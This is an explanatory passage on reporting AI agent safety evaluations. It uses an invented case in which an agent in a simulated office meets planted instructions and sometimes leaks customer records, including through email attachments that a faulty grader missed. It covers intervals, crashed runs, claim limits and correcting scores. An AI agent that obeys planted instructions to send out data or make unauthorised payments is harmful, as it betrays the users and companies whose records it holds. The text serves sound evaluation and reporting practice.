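*SafeClawBench* (2026), a real benchmark with 600 cases, publishes a similar record. For models hosted by a provider, it gives the exact model name used in the request, the call parameters, and digests of the prompts and code. The entry for its main grading model, GPT-5.4, also records that the software cut each agent response to 3,000 characters before grading. Readers need to know this because anything harmful after that point couldn't affect the grade.

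Runs can go ungraded for reasons other than crashes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines an airline customer-service test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. One general-purpose harness often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only 51% of its runs were graded. The leaderboard stored the rest as failures. Grading them raised the harness's accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap to a harness written for the benchmark. Liu recommends printing the graded share beside every score. For Heron 2, that share is 588 of 600, or 98%.

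### The numbers

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Harm rate | 6 of 588 scored runs from 60 templates (1.0%) |
| Exact 95% interval, if the runs were independent | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| 95% interval with a correlation of 0.1 within templates | about 0.2% to 2.7% |
| Range if all crashed runs were harmless or all were harmful | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| Effective sample size at a correlation of 0.1 | about 310 |
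| Payment tasks | 0 of 200 harmful; 95% upper bound 1.5% if the runs were independent, about 2.1% at a correlation of 0.1 |

The intervals are two-sided, and the payment bounds are one-sided.

The harmful rate could be anywhere from 1.0% (6 of 600), if none of the 12 crashed runs were harmful, to 3.0% (18 of 600), if all of them were. The 3.0% figure is above the upper end of both intervals. Readers can narrow this range by checking the raw results, which include the crashed runs up to the point of failure. Each crashed run in which the agent had leaked a record would raise the lower end.

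The correlation of 0.1 comes from where the harm occurred. One template produced three of the six harmful runs, and three other templates produced one each. Miller's clustered standard error takes this grouping into account. For a harm rate, it is very close to

SE = (1/n) × √Σ(h − mp)²,

where n is the number of scored runs, p is the overall harm rate, and the sum covers all templates, each with m scored runs and h harmful ones. The template with three harmful runs contributes (3 − 0.10)², or 8.4. The three templates with one each contribute 2.4 together, and the other 56 contribute 0.6. The standard error is therefore √11.4/588, or 0.57 percentage points, compared with 0.41 if the runs were independent. The variance is about 1.9 times as large, which matches a correlation of 0.1 in groups of ten. Dividing 588 by 1.9 gives the effective sample size of about 310.

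Six harmful runs are too few to estimate the correlation well. The standard error would be 1.0 points if all six had come from one template and 0.39 points if they had come from six different templates. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side also works badly, because it would start below zero, at −0.1%. The table therefore gives a beta-binomial interval beside the exact one, as Kaur advises.

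No harm was observed in the 200 payment tasks, which come from 20 complete templates. This result makes an unauthorised payment rate of 1% less plausible relative to 0.5%, but only by a factor of 2.7 if the tasks were independent and about 2.0 at a correlation of 0.1. On Kaur's ladder of claims, it supports only halving the odds of elevated risk.

All these intervals treat the templates as a random sample of similar office tasks, and the report should state this assumption.

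### The claim ceiling

The strongest statement that the result supports takes two sentences:

> "In a simulated office, under harness commit 7c1e9a4 and the recorded settings, grader 1.0 detected harm caused by heron-2-2026-08-11 in 6 of 588 scored runs (1.0%; 95% interval about 0.2% to 2.7%, allowing for shared templates). The grader detected no unauthorised payment in 200 tasks, but the rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 2.1%."

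The first sentence names the harness along with the model, as Gertler and colleagues recommend. The words "that grader 1.0 detected" allow for harm the grader missed. NIST similarly presented the figures from CAISI's search for cheating as what its current tool had detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

*RAGWarrant* (2026), which concerns systems that retrieve documents before answering, also uses the term "claim ceiling". The ceiling lets authors claim less than the evidence supports, but never more. A team could therefore shorten the statement to "we observed harm in some runs", but it could not omit the harness and report the 1.0% as a property of Heron 2.

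The report then states what the result does not show:

- "We tested one harness. Other tools, prompts or step limits could change the rate."
- "We wrote the planted instructions before the test, so we have no rate for an attacker who adapts to the agent."
- "We invented the company and its records. The rate does not predict incidents in actual use."
- "The grader checks outgoing data, deletions and payments. It cannot detect an agent reading confidential records that it did not need."
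- "Of the 582 runs without detected harm, the agent completed the task in 431, refused in 97 and ran out of steps in 54. Those 54 are not evidence of safe behaviour."
- "We did not look for signs that the agent recognised the test."

A customer also needs to know when the result stops applying to a product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a summary document for each deployed agent, with a period of validity and a list of changes that would void it. For Heron 2, the list would include a new snapshot, an edited system prompt and a new tool. After any of these changes, the old result would still be true of the configuration tested but would no longer describe the product on sale.

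### Three sentences from a press release

A press office might shorten the report in ways that sound harmless:

| Press release | Conflicting item in the report | Accurate alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "In 600 tests, Heron 2 caused harm only six times." | The reporting rule: the grader scored 588 runs, and nobody knows how the other 12 would have ended | "We found harm in 6 of 588 scored runs. Another 12 crashed." |
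| "Heron 2 does not make unauthorised payments." | The payment result: the upper bound is about 2.1%, not zero | "We found no unauthorised payments in 200 simulated tasks, but the true rate could be as high as about 2%." |
| "Heron 2 is 99% safe in any office software." | The harness: the team tested a single commit | "In our test harness, we detected harm in 1% of simulated office tasks." |

The problem in the first sentence is the easiest to miss because the number of harmful runs is correct. The third sentence has a further problem, since "99% safe" counts as successes the 54 runs in which the agent ran out of steps.

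Software can catch some of these errors. Before publication, the validator in *RAGWarrant* checks a result's wording against what its evidence class allows. A similar check could flag words such as "never" or "any" in a claim based on a test of one harness, though a person would still have to judge whether the sentence was misleading.

### Version 1.1

Two weeks later in the invented example, an outside researcher opens a run that the grader scored as harmless. In that run, the agent emailed a customer list to an outside address as an attachment. Grader 1.0 read the text of each email but never opened the attachments because of a wrong file path.

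The team repairs the grader and rescores the same 588 runs. The team now finds 15 harmful runs, the original six plus nine that leaked records through attachments.

| Item | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 1.0, commit b20d5f1 | 1.1, commit e68a03c |
| Harm rate | 6 of 588 (1.0%) | 15 of 588 (2.6%) |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.4% to 2.2% | 1.4% to 4.2% |
| Interval at a correlation of 0.1 | about 0.2% to 2.7% | about 1.1% to 4.8% |
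| Range for crashed runs | 1.0% to 3.0% | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Payment tasks | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Raw results | sha256:5d07…e94b | sha256:5d07…e94b |

The snapshot, run dates, decoding settings, harness and environment also stay the same, because the team ran nothing new. The team updates the claim ceiling with the new grader, rate and interval. The number of completed tasks without detected harm falls from 431 to 422.

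The corrected rate of 2.6% lies outside the first exact interval, which allowed for chance in the runs but not for grading errors. The wider interval happens to include 2.6%, but it did not allow for grading errors either. A larger test with the same grader would have produced a narrower interval around the wrong rate.

Rescoring can introduce new errors. Liu describes a case in τ²-bench where the rescoring command failed to recognise the format of four stored files. It rebuilt the test environment without the simulated user's tools, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command gave warnings about individual calls but still printed a score. The Back Office team should therefore rerun grader 1.0 on the stored files and confirm that it finds the same six harmful runs. People should then read the nine new cases and a sample of the runs that both graders marked harmless, since the repaired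 grader could still be missing harmful runs.

Liu asks that any rescoring include a list of every changed score. The list here has nine entries, all changed from harmless to harmful. With the list, a reader who disagrees with one of the changes can recalculate the rate.

The team should also keep the old scores available. Inspect can add new scores to a stored log, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to do this with several grading models and save each result to its own file. The command described in UK AISI's *inspect score* can also overwrite existing scores, so the team should not use that option.

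AI developers already publish some corrections this way. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the date when one benchmark score changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company published the correct numbers for a coding test in another document on 5 August 2025 but did not fix the original card until 2 September, four weeks later.

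A correction posted on a website can also fail to reach people who have already downloaded the data. After Liu reported errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, its maintainers confirmed them and added notes to the site within five weeks, but the archived files did not change. Liu recommends putting a machine-readable list of errors in the archive. The Back Office team can add such a list in a new version of its deposit without changing the 600 trajectories or their original manifest, so the digest printed in version 1.0 still matches.

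### What would have been lost

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a correction of this kind. Chen had stored 4,320 runs of four models on tau-bench. The benchmark's grading function replays the reference solution in the agent's database and does not restore the database afterwards. Chen's harness scored each run again after this step, so it checked the result of the reference solution instead of the agent's result. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it does not read the database a second time.

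Chen could not repeat the original runs because the benchmark has no fixed seed and the provider offers no permanent model versions. Instead, Chen replayed the stored tool calls in a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the stored ones exactly, which is strong evidence that the replay was faithful. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual models lost between 24 and 34 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Chen published the old and corrected labels side by side.

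If the Back Office team had kept only its scores, the nine leaks would have stayed recorded as harmless. The outside researcher would have had no attachment to open, and perhaps nobody would have noticed the fault. Even if the team had found the bug in the code, it could only have rerun the test, and only if the snapshot was still available. At a true rate of 2.6%, a second set of runs could easily contain 10 harmful cases or 20. The team could not have told how much of the difference from the original six came from the grader and how much from chance.

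Keeping the text of the emails without their attachments would have been almost as bad, because the trajectories would have looked complete but grader 1.1 would have had no attachments to open.
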